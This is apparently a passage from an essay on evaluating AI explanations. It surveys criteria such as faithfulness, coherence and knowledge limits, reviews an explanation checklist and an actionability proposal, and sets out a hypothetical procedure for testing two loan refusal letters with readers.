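In this list, correctness means faithfulness and coherence means plausibility. Keeping them separate prevents evaluators from substituting one for the other, but the list has no weights or pass marks. A letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason for a decision, when the system ignores debt, could do well on most of the twelve properties. Some properties also conflict, such as completeness and compactness.

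For many of the properties, Nauta and colleagues collected tests that need no participants. To test correctness, for example, a researcher can scramble the model's learned parameters and see whether the explanations change. Explanations that stay the same can't depend on how the model works, though explanations that change may still be wrong. Another test applies the explanation method to a simple model whose reasoning is already known.

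None of the six correctness tests in the overview was mainly associated with textual explanations. Researchers had used them mostly on feature attributions and heat maps, so these older methods offer little help for evaluating sentences. The overview covers work only up to 2020, and researchers have since developed other tests, such as inserting a word into the input and checking whether the explanation includes it.

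Most researchers who introduced a method and tested it with numbers measured only one or two of the properties. In 73 papers they measured exactly one, often coherence. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify measurements taken over time, adopts the list and names five of the properties: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree, so even this more thorough evaluation doesn't show how a reader would interpret the result.

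A shorter list of criteria can still mix up qualities that it is meant to separate. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) propose judging an explanation by how well it generalizes, how faithful it is, and its "persuasibility". They warn against relying on user satisfaction alone, but they define persuasibility as usefulness to people and measure it by satisfaction or ease of understanding, even though people can be satisfied with explanations that don't help them.

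NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) requires a system to supply reasons, and requires its explanations to be understandable and accurate. A system could meet the first requirement with any reason, true or false. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is missing from most other lists. It requires a system to recognise when it is outside the conditions it was designed for or isn't confident enough. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the lender had developed its scoring system on people with regular salaries, a letter to a self-employed applicant should mention that the score may be unreliable. Phillips and colleagues review ways to test understanding and accuracy, but found too little work on knowledge limits to discuss testing them.

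They also compare AI explanations with people's explanations of their own decisions, which they judge largely unreliable. Jurors, for example, often misunderstand forensic scientists' explanations of their evidence. Human explanations are therefore useful as a baseline but do not define quality well.

### A checklist for the text alone

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues went further than most and tried out their criteria on a large collection of texts. Their checklist, *Rubrik's Cube*, borrows the idea of a marking guide from schools. It sorts explanations into three types, each of which includes everything in the one before:

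- A *commentary* states a choice and a reason. It has to be grammatical, well worded, connected, concise, appropriate and coherent.
- A *justification* adds evidence, which has to be plausible.
- An *argument* adds emotional appeals and qualifying phrases, and the writer's position has to be clear.

The evaluator answers yes or no to each question and stops at the first level where the text fails.

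Seven people and six language models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, faulty arguments, reading passages and students' essays, and explained their choices, producing about 26,000 explanations. Two experts and GPT-4o used the checklist to evaluate 920 of them.

The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed criteria. The team designed the agreement measure to give partial credit for near misses, so these figures aren't comparable with the much lower agreement scores in other studies. Most explanations were justifications, and the team noticed that language models' preference for that label could inflate the scores. GPT-4o scored 0.841 and 0.86 on the same measure, but only 0.476 on another measure the team designed to account for this preference.

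Few explanations failed. Those written by language models nearly always failed because they weren't concise, while those written by people more often lacked coherence. The order of the questions probably exaggerates the importance of conciseness, because a wordy text fails as a commentary, which ends the evaluation before anyone checks whether its evidence is plausible.

The researchers left out fidelity and transparency because they wanted criteria for any explanation, not just those about AI systems. The lender's short letter would probably count as a good commentary, since it concisely states a decision and a reason. It would keep that grade even if the lender switched to a system that ignored debt. The long letter adds evidence in the form of points, but an evaluator who found it implausible that a postcode should matter could mark the letter down even though it is accurate. The checklist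 is good for editing letters whose content someone has already verified.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a different goal. They argue that self-explanations are most valuable when they help people make better decisions and act on them, and that evaluators should measure this directly. They suggest three uses, each with its own test:

- A model could put a technical explanation into plain words. Evaluators would check whether non-experts interpret it correctly and know when to trust the system, overrule it or ask a person.
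- A model could give a decision-maker arguments, such as the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and leave the decision to the doctor. Evaluators would measure accuracy, time, workload and harmful mistakes, compared with having no explanation.
- Several models could contribute different views to a group discussion. Evaluators would look at the variety of arguments, whether the group settled on an answer too early, and how good its decision was.

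They still hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it. They also reject the existing tests of faithfulness for language models, so evaluators can't yet establish whether a self-explanation is faithful.

The condition also seems too strict for the second use, because a doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's records, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend treating such texts as arguments, not as accounts of the model. The condition still holds for the loan applicant, who needs the system's real reasons.

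For texts that put technical results into words, the paper recommends restricting what the language model may write and checking its output before anyone sees it. For example, the lender could let software insert the points from the scoring sheet and reject any letter that mentions a factor not on it. The paper is an opinion piece, and its authors acknowledge that they haven't tested any of their proposals.

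### A combined test of the two loan letters

The procedure below combines these proposals with the experiments on prediction and decisions. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and each part has the weaknesses of the studies it comes from.

The lender first identifies the reader and the purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest considering how much time readers have, how experienced they are, and whether they want to understand one decision or the whole system. Here the reader is a refused applicant with no training in finance and a few minutes to spare, who wants to know what to change before reapplying. Another applicant may want to contest the decision, which needs a separate criterion. The lender should set both criteria before seeing any results. For reapplying, a letter might pass if at least 80% of readers choose a plan that would get the loan approved.

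The lender next tests whether the letters name the real causes. It changes the factors in many applications, one at a time and in combination, and compares the resulting decisions with the letters. It can measure the correlation between how much each factor influences the decision and whether the letter mentions it, so that a letter gets no credit for listing everything. The lender rejects any letter that names a false cause, however clear it is. The long letter passes, and so does the short one unless readers take "because" to mean that clearing the debt would have been enough for approval.

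The lender then divides readers into four groups, which receive no letter, the short letter, the long letter, or a letter written by an experienced loan officer. The readers predict the decision on changed applications, and the lender calculates the simulatability gain for each letter. It should separately report the case where only the debt changes, since an average can hide that error.

Readers are then shown some correct refusals and some wrong ones, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment. In one wrong refusal, for example, a clerk has mistyped the income. Readers choose what to change or whether to object, and the lender counts justified and unjustified objections separately. Otherwise, a letter that discouraged every objection could look successful because most refusals were right.

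In the last step, after trying to use the letter, readers rate its clarity and the effort it took, and add comments. The lender doesn't use these answers to judge whether the letter is true.

Some of the results follow from the scoring rules, without any participants:

| Test | Short letter | Long letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factors named | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Effect of clearing only the debt | Suggests approval, which is wrong | Readers can't tell without the pass mark |
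| Clue that the income is wrong | None | A surprisingly low income score |
| Clue that postcode counts | None | 2 of 20 points |
| Clarity and effort | Only readers can tell | Only readers can tell |

Neither letter is good enough for someone who wants to reapply. The table suggests that the long letter should state the pass mark. It should also include the income the lender used, because an applicant will spot a wrong salary more easily than a wrong score. An average of the five rows would have hidden the need for both changes.

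The procedure requires many readers and repeated tests. Suppose 50% of the readers of one letter choose a plan that works, compared with 70% of the readers of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 93 readers per letter. If the second figure is only 60%, it needs nearly 400 per letter. The lender would need separate studies for applicants who read the letters in another language and for loan officers. It also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the scoring system or the letters.

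Real applicants would provide the best evidence, but it could take them months to clear a debt and reapply, and those who do may differ from those who give up. It would also be unethical for the lender to keep sending real applicants the short letter just to count how many it misleads, once it knows that the letter gives people a false idea of what to do. The test would have to use volunteers with made-up files instead, which would be somewhat less realistic.

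A small lender could save money by doing the cheap steps first. With a scoring sheet, checking the causes takes an afternoon. A handful of readers can reveal a sentence that nobody understands, although they can't show that one letter is better than another. With a chatbot, readers are no harder to find, but checking the causes becomes the harder step. There is no scoring sheet, so evaluators have to run many edited prompts several times each, and they still find only some of what produced the answer.
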